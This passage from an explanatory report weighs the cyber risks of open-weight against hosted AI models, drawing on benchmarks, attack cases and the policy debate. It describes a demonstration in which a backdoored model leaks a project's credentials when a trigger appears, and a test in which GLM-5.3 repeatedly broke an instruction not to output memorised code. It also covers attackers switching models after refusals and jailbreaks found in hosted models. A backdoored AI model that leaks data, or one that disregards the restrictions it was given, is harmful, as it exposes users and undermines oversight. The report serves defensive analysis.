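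Reducing a model's skills has a clear advantage over relying on refusals, because persuading a model to write an exploit achieves little if it can't write one that works. But defenders lose the ability too, and the developer can't restore it for defenders it trusts unless it hosts a second, more capable version.

Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, which is the most cautious option. This preserves every safeguard in the table but removes the privacy and independence that lead many people to choose open weights.

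### Making weights harder to alter

Developers can also try to make a model resistant to tampering. One approach is to simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights so that it fails or damages the model's general abilities. The resistance is a matter of degree, because someone with enough time, data and computing power could in principle train almost any skill into almost any model.

A modified copy of an open-weight model keeps working and anyone can pass it on, so one person who removes a safeguard can do so for many others. A removal cost of $100,000 would stop nearly every individual user, but it won't protect the public if one well-funded group pays it and publishes the result. Tamper resistance therefore has to hold against the most capable person willing to share a copy, not the average user.

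Refusal training on its own doesn't meet this standard, as the tests on GLM-5.3 showed.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

A developer can also announce a model and hold back the weights for a while. NTIA describes this as staged release, which widens access gradually so that researchers have time to find problems at one stage before the next begins.

In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use that time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, while selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing flaws and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 rated high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel and other very widely used software.

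Warning the owners of vulnerable software was probably the most useful part. Once people have installed a patch for a flaw, it no longer matters who has the model. But two weeks is very little time for volunteers who maintain free software to fix hundreds of serious flaws, and users then have to install the fixes. NTIA cites an estimate that substantial research into a model's risks generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

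Anthropic gave defenders much more time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations from April. By late September, those defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic could keep the restrictions because it never published the weights, whereas Z.ai had committed to a date.

The delay did less to strengthen the model's own safeguards. Irregular tested the version Z.ai officially released after the two weeks of work, and the model refused none of the 13 attacks. Z.ai may have wanted it to help with security tasks that weren't openly malicious, as GLM-5.2 did, or the strengthening may not have worked. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers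 say*.

According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that even after a delay, it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

### What a company can add

A company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff has to do much of the work a hosted provider would otherwise do. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, that work includes controlling access, keeping logs, monitoring use, red-teaming the system and enforcing the company's policies.

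Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA give similar advice in joint guidance on open-weight models, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises. They argue that open weights don't determine a system's risk by themselves, because it also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Since a retrained model may arrive long after a new threat, they recommend several layers of controls that a company can update quickly:

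- filters on what goes into the model and checks on what comes out
- limits on who can use the model and how fast they can send requests
- human oversight

For the filters and checks, a company can use a guard model, a ready-made classifier for prompts and answers. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two examples with public weights. A guard model does much the same job as the text classifiers on a hosted service, so it has the same trouble telling attackers from defenders. The company has an advantage, though, because it knows which employees work in security and can apply looser settings to them without asking for proof.

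A company that runs an open-weight model can train an activation probe, unlike a customer of a hosted model. But few companies will have the labelled examples or expertise to do so, so most will probably rely on guard models.

Network limits protect against data exfiltration more directly. The company lists the addresses to which the model's machine may send data, and a firewall blocks everything else. If an agent tries to upload customer records to an unlisted server, the upload fails, whether the agent was following instructions from a dishonest employee or a malicious web page, or acting on its own mistaken plan. But the firewall must allow the services that staff need, and a thief with an account on one of them could receive the data there.

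An instruction in the prompt is a much weaker control. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had also found closed models relying on memorised code, although no instruction forbade it in those tests. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions.

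All these controls protect a company from its model and its staff, but they do nothing to stop an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware.

### Backdoored weights

People who download a model also have to trust that nobody has tampered with it, for example by adding a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, which sets off a hidden behaviour.

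In a demonstration, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Its researchers then ran the model inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. The user is the victim of this data theft, and the researchers warned that almost nothing companies currently run would detect it.

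Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe found that small changes to the built-in memory of some newer models can also plant a lasting backdoor. In one controlled experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor if the testers don't know the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million prompts. A company that tests 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If staff then send 100,000 prompts a day, the trigger will appear about once every ten days.

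Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A developer can sign a model file by computing its short digital fingerprint and combining that with a secret key. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. A company that downloads the file computes the fingerprint again and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches the signed one. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record its integrity as an open risk.

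A signature shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the developer trained the model honestly or on clean data. Researchers at F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, point out that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data. They were writing about Chinese models, but they also name American, French and other models and say none is free of security limitations.

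Signatures also stop being useful when a company alters the model. Many companies compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, or train it further on their own documents. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that such changes can weaken a model's built-in protections while its performance stays the same. A company that tests only the altered model's performance could miss this, so it needs to repeat the safety tests on the version its staff will use.

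Developers have often distributed model weights in Pickle, a file format that can run any program hidden inside it when someone loads the file, and attackers have used such files to deliver malware. Download sites scan for malicious files, but F5 Labs warns companies not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee. A company can reduce the risk by choosing a format that stores only numbers and by first opening any new file on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

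## How far do open-weight models trail in cyber capability, and who misuses them?

Once someone has removed a downloaded model's refusals, its usefulness to an attacker depends mainly on its hacking skill. Governments and companies measured that skill several times in 2026 by giving open-weight and closed models the same simulated hacking tasks. On most measures, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. However, attackers have mostly chosen cheap, permissive models over the most capable ones.

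### The UK study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the likeliest leaders in cyber skill among open-weight models when they came out.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 normally require ten years in the field. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

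AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was released.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of simulations. The simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

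CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as level with Opus 4.6's. The four-month figure therefore looks fairly reliable for GLM-5.2, at least on tasks of this kind.

### A short lag can hide a large difference

A lag in months measures how long ago closed models were at the level open-weight models have now reached, not how much closed models have improved since. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and neither open-weight model in its study came close to matching them.

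*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, indicates how large that jump was. It uses ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. The test contains 898 known flaws, and a model has two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. Opus 4.6, from February, succeeded on 15 of them using the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview, from April, succeeded on 157. GLM-5.2 was not included, but if it is about as good as Opus 4.6, its four-month lag in June meant that it could exploit about a tenth as many of these flaws as Mythos Preview.

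AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Four months may be enough after a small improvement, but defenders have far more to fix in that time after a jump like the one in April.

### What ExploitBench measures

Several of the newer results come from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd created it to measure the ability to turn a crash into control of the machine. Many flaws only make a program crash, and gaining control takes an attacker much more work.

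For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Software checks which of 16 milestones the model has reached, ranging from triggering the flaw, through reading and changing memory, to running any code the attacker wants inside V8. The last milestone counts as a full exploit.

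The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers count successes. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, or about half. They ran three trials under each of two sets of instructions and counted a flaw if any trial succeeded. In September, Anthropic counted every attempt separately and reported 56 full exploits in 410 attempts, or about one in seven. The figures are compatible because a model that usually fails can still succeed once in several tries.

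ExploitBench doesn't test writing spyware or uploading stolen files, and AISI doesn't list either skill for its short tasks. Much of that work is easier than exploiting a browser, so open-weight models' lag on these tests is a poor guide to their ability to write ordinary malware. Many older open-weight models are probably good enough for that.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, as it produced no full exploits for the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged about 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but well behind the leading US models' 28.5.

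One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole network attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, although in a real network the failed attempts might alert the victim.

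GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Anthropic also ran 100 tasks from its own benchmark, which require a model to take control of a program's execution. ITmedia reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them. With guidance from human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

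In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 reached that level on ExploitBench about three months later. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimated more broadly that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times. That fits the ExploitBench result, since Mythos Preview was four months old when GLM-5.3 appeared.

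In Irregular's tests on long attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

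| Test | Open-weight result | Closed-model result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, four months older |
| The Last Ones, average step out of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws fully exploited | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: about 20 of 41 |
| ExploitBench, Anthropic's attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
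| Irregular's long attacks | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a separate test |

### Why the tests give different gaps

Open-weight models tend to look further behind on long attacks, and much of this may be because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time will complete the attack 38% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete it only 3% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, which usually weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

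The choice of comparison model matters just as much. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April that was no longer its strongest, while the UK and US institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best models available. The result of "50 against 56" therefore shows only that the gap had closed with Mythos Preview, not with the strongest models.

Memorisation can also distort the scores. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. Help Net Security reports that the model drew on code memorised in training in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what has changed. ExploitBench uses published flaws in open-source software, so models' training data may include information about them too. Closed models also draw on memorised material, so memorisation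 makes absolute scores less reliable but doesn't clearly favour open or closed models.

UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the US models' classifiers and other external safeguards in the Kimi K3 comparison. This is the right way to compare capability, but an ordinary customer of a hosted model can't access all the capability the test measured.

### What it costs to run them

At advertised prices, the open-weight models in AISI's study were much cheaper than the closed models they matched. A network attack that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

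These comparisons slightly favour cheap models, because tasks that both models always solve are probably easy, and a weaker model may need many more attempts on harder work. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* describes an example that CAISI found in 2025. Despite DeepSeek's low list prices, OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 at about 35% lower cost once the testers counted retries. V4-Pro's advantage in AISI's figures is so large that retries are unlikely to cancel it out.

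A downloaded model has no usage fee, but it still needs hardware. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. For a small job, the model developer's API costs a few dollars and needs no setup.

Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. The human time may matter more than the computing time or the price.

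### The ARTEX attacks

The largest known case involving a model with public weights began on 17 October 2026. The US security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies among the targets. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

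The number of victims depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor (hidden software that lets an intruder return). It also told CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike infers with only moderate confidence.

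The attackers used familiar methods but worked unusually fast. A human hacker might type 40 commands an hour, while the agents sometimes exceeded 1,500. A person still chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at key points. In one intrusion, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 copy of a Greek government mail directory, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. The keys still worked, probably because the organisation had not changed them in four years, and no AI safeguard could have fixed that.

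Vapor Panda's agents ran inside ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the group wasn't forced to use DeepSeek. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, much as copies of withdrawn model weights would.

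Other groups use ARTEX too. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page describes an earlier ARTEX campaign that stole data from South Korean financial organisations. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people in that campaign. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the alert's finding that Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' ARTEX systems, led by DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' mix of ability, low cost and few visible guardrails.

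Researchers disagree about how alarming these attacks are. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike called Vapor Panda's campaign the first by a state-linked group using agents on this scale. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team described it as a warning shot from unskilled hackers, and said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. Nambiar is right that a person was still in charge, but "unskilled" is harder to accept for a group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 and that broke into several governments' systems, even if it used old techniques.

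### Using DeepSeek is not the same as running it locally

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells access to its models through an API. An attacker who uses the API is using a hosted model, which DeepSeek could in principle monitor. Reports that hackers "used DeepSeek" therefore don't by themselves show that they used the public weights.

In one well-documented case, the attacker used the hosted service. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in China whose agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's API. He had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was his. He used Claude's coding agent only for connection tests. Unit 42 thinks the Western providers' controls probably led him to choose the most permissive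 model.

His agent searched for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them without further instructions, but every recorded attempt failed because the targets lacked the settings that the exploits needed. Working by hand, he stole data from three organisations. Refusals from Western models led him to switch to another model but did not stop him, and the substitute contributed little to the thefts.

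The evidence on where Vapor Panda's model ran is inconclusive. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have saved money by running models on its own systems, but also mentions possible paid subscriptions to other models. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has described a clearer example of private use in attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. According to Help Net Security, the model ran on the attackers' own control server, while the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out commands. The attackers had control of administrator accounts within three to four days of installing the program.

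### Why attackers settle for less than the best

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3 when it spoke to reporters in 2026, although it considered the model more powerful than DeepSeek's. It believes Kimi K3 is too expensive for hackers to run. In the Straits Times article *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse. Their guardrails don't keep everyone away, though. The same article describes a Chinese seller of hacking software that turned to ChatGPT for help decrypting stolen messages.

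Token prices help explain DeepSeek's appeal. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the allowance in AISI's simulated attack. At the average prices of AISI's runs, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with V4-Pro, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with Opus. The group's actual bill would have depended on which DeepSeek model it used and how much text the model wrote. A government can afford any of these sums to target one ministry, but the difference would matter to a criminal trying hundreds of targets, most of which yield nothing.

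Some attackers avoid paying for computing. Amazon recorded an ARTEX operation that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the computing that found more keys. An open-weight model is free to download but still costs money to run, so a stolen account at a hosted provider can be worth more to a thief.

The cases suggest that attackers weigh a model's capability, price and refusals together, and accept one that is good enough. The four-month lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models doesn't protect an organisation that still uses keys from 2022. The lag matters more for software whose flaws only the strongest models can exploit.

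### Models inside malware

Malware that calls a hosted model depends on an account that the provider can close. If the malware carried its own small model instead, it would need neither an account nor an internet connection to write new code.

In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is feasible using seven open-weight models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GLM-5.3's size. Each model had to write code for two tasks an intruder might need after breaking in: listing folder contents and creating a backdoor. The models had to write the code in Python and in Lua, which is rarer in training data.

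The results varied greatly with how the researchers set the task, and larger models were not always better. In the best setup, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a Pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts works) of 100% in three of the four combinations of job and language, and 99.2% in the other. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 62% of the time on each attempt would reach 99.2%, since 1 − (1 − 0.62)⁵ ≈ 0.992. Malware that could test its own code before using it could discard the failures.

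Reliability is therefore not the main obstacle for simple tasks like these. Hortea and colleagues conclude that the models still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware. At two bytes per parameter, the best one takes up 3 gigabytes, which would make it slow to deliver and easy to notice in memory. The researchers expect this obstacle to shrink as small models improve. The study tested two narrow tasks in a laboratory and doesn't show that a model of this size could plan an intrusion.

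### What nobody can count

Private use leaves no provider logs, so investigators have often relied on attackers' mistakes to learn about the model. Unit 42 could read the hacker's files because his agent had accidentally exposed his whole working folder online. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed online. Attackers who keep their servers private are much less likely to appear in such reports.

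TeamT5 could not always identify the model, even with some of the attackers' scripts and logs. DeepSeek dominates the known ARTEX systems, but that doesn't establish its share of all AI-assisted attacks, let alone how many attackers run it locally. By contrast, Hortea and colleagues cite earlier research in which OpenAI was the provider that criminals targeted and used most.

Victims can still see what happens on their own networks, wherever the model runs. Meyers says organisations can detect and resist agent-driven attacks if they have a clear view of their systems and monitor them around the clock. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. These counts combine hosted and local models, and some of the rise may reflect investigators learning what to look for.

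## Do monitored hosted models make people safer than local ones?

The answer depends partly on whose safety is at stake. A hospital that fears ransomware wants attackers to have worse tools, whoever supplies them. A law firm that uses AI on its clients' files mostly wants those files to stay private. A security team wants a model that will help during a break-in. These interests can conflict. For example, stored conversations help a provider catch a thief but also put the law firm's documents on someone else's servers.

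### The case for hosted models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a post on the company's website on 27 July 2026 that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release.

The ability to act after release may matter more than the quality of the safeguards at launch. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can still fix those weaknesses for every user, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

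The same article covers an evaluation by SaferAI, another non-profit. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading hosted models in skill, and it refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", since a slightly weaker model that never refuses can be more dangerous. CAISI, the US testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 declined most openly malicious requests, so its lack of refusals in SaferAI's test may partly reflect how the tasks were worded. Opus 4.7's refusals would also have made it useless to a penetration tester who needed help with the same tasks.

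In *The Defender's Window*, published on 17 August, OpenAI president Greg Brockman urges organisations to find and fix their own security flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up. He tried this on his personal website with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to the public. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, though he thinks many were probably not exploitable on their own.

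A hospital can't let an agent rebuild its network in an afternoon, as the owner of a simple personal website might. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The head start therefore helps most where one company can fix a flaw for everyone, as a browser maker can, and least where thousands of organisations must each make their own repairs.

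### The July letter

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir. PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and the August version lists more than 200. OpenAI, Brockman's company, also signed, so it supports open weights in general while warning about the most capable ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, which had alarmed Silicon Valley and led the Trump administration to consider action against Chinese developers.

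The signatories say that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let organisations control their own data without depending on one provider. They also make three claims about security:

- Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.
- Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

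They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Privacy and independence are the strongest arguments for local models because they follow directly from where the model runs. A law firm with a model on its own server doesn't have to trust a provider's data retention policy. Price also matters. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a US congressional report that found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A security team with a fixed budget could use similar savings to check far more of its code.

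The argument about scrutiny relies on a comparison with open-source software, and I would say the comparison only half works.

Researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they can't learn through an API, and AISI says some of its own safety work requires access to weights. But nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can by reading code. Fixes also spread differently, because most people who run open-source software want security patches, while a criminal doesn't want to install a version of a model that refuses more.

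Hugging Face's experience in July, when hosted models blocked its investigation, is the best evidence that defenders need open models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites it against the claim that open models are the dangerous ones. Verified access could also have solved Hugging Face's problem, but many defenders can't get it. Yadav, in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, notes that the early-access programmes barely cover the Global South. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available, so he thinks most countries will have to build their cyber defences on open models.

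Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Amodei acknowledges that some people have accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. It also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that Platformer regards as mostly a lobbying effort.

### Amodei's response and the replies

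Amodei responded to the letter in a post on 27 July. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights. Misuse comes second. He proposes three measures:

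- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's
- mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agrees with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

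The signatories wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety and that defenders need comparable tools. Both claims could be true even if attackers gain more than defenders. Amodei's example comes from biology, where he fears that a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. Cyber defence can be much faster, because a company can sometimes patch a flaw within hours of finding it, and the model that finds the flaw can often help to fix it. Brockman thinks AI may eventually favour defenders. Amodei proposes testing to find out, which is reasonable, but a test of a model's skill won't by itself show whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

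David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The main reason to test open models early is that nobody can recall the weights if a later test finds a problem, and the comparison with licences leaves this out.

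The argument continued in November, when Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, answered that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. He added that businesses are responsible for securing the systems they deploy, which is good advice for companies but doesn't address the use of models by attackers.

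### What if blocked attackers switch models?

The most serious objection to safeguards on hosted models is that a blocked attacker can download an open-weight model and carry on. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) no longer believe that anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious people. His newsletter, Risky Business, describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them work out the details, and argues that the same person could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. OpenAI has also written that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm.

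A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose safeguards stop a share s of misuse on hosted models. A share d of the people they stop switch to an open-weight model, which works r times as well for the attack. Then:

net reduction in harm = s(1 − d·r)

Suppose 100 people each make one equally harmful attempt on a hosted model, with invented values of 0.8 for s, 0.5 for d and 0.7 for r. The safeguards stop 80 attempts and miss 20. Of the 80 people stopped, 40 switch to an open model, where they do as much harm as 28 successful attempts on the hosted model. The total harm equals that of 48 successful attempts, 52% less than if all 100 had succeeded. If everyone who is stopped switches and the open model works equally well, d and r are both 1 and the safeguards prevent no harm, however good the classifiers are.

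The values below are also invented, to show how the result changes with the attacker and the task:

| Case | s | d | r | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user who wants simple spyware | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Determined criminal who wants simple spyware | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Determined criminal who wants a new browser exploit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Better classifiers help little in the second case. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the reduction from 0.08 to only 0.095, and would probably make the provider block more legitimate work. The same improvement for the browser exploit increases the reduction from 0.58 to 0.69. Providers therefore have more reason to accept false alarms on tasks that open models do badly.

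Researchers have measured s only in tests, not in real use. In one test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 undisguised exploit attempts.

Ratios of test scores are rough substitutes for r, and they disagree. GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56, which suggests a value of about 0.9. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in AISI's simulated network, against 28.5 for the leading US models, which suggests 0.6. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, which would make r zero for that task. A model with half the score might do much more or much less than half the damage.

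Nobody appears to have measured d. Bianco asserts that state-sponsored attackers "simply moved" to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but gives no figures. Unit 42 studied one hacker who switched to DeepSeek after refusals from Western models. A provider can sometimes recognise a banned user who returns with a new account, but it can't see one who has moved to a private machine.

The model also leaves out some effects. Switching takes time, and a criminal delayed by a week may miss the opportunity. On the other hand, an attacker who switches becomes harder to watch, so the provider may never learn whom to warn. Some attackers start with a local model and never encounter a hosted model's safeguards. r could also exceed 1 for someone who values not having an account closed halfway through an attack.

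### The marginal risk of releasing weights

In the displacement model, the set of available open-weight models is fixed. A developer deciding whether to publish new weights has to consider the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it would add beyond what other tools already allow.

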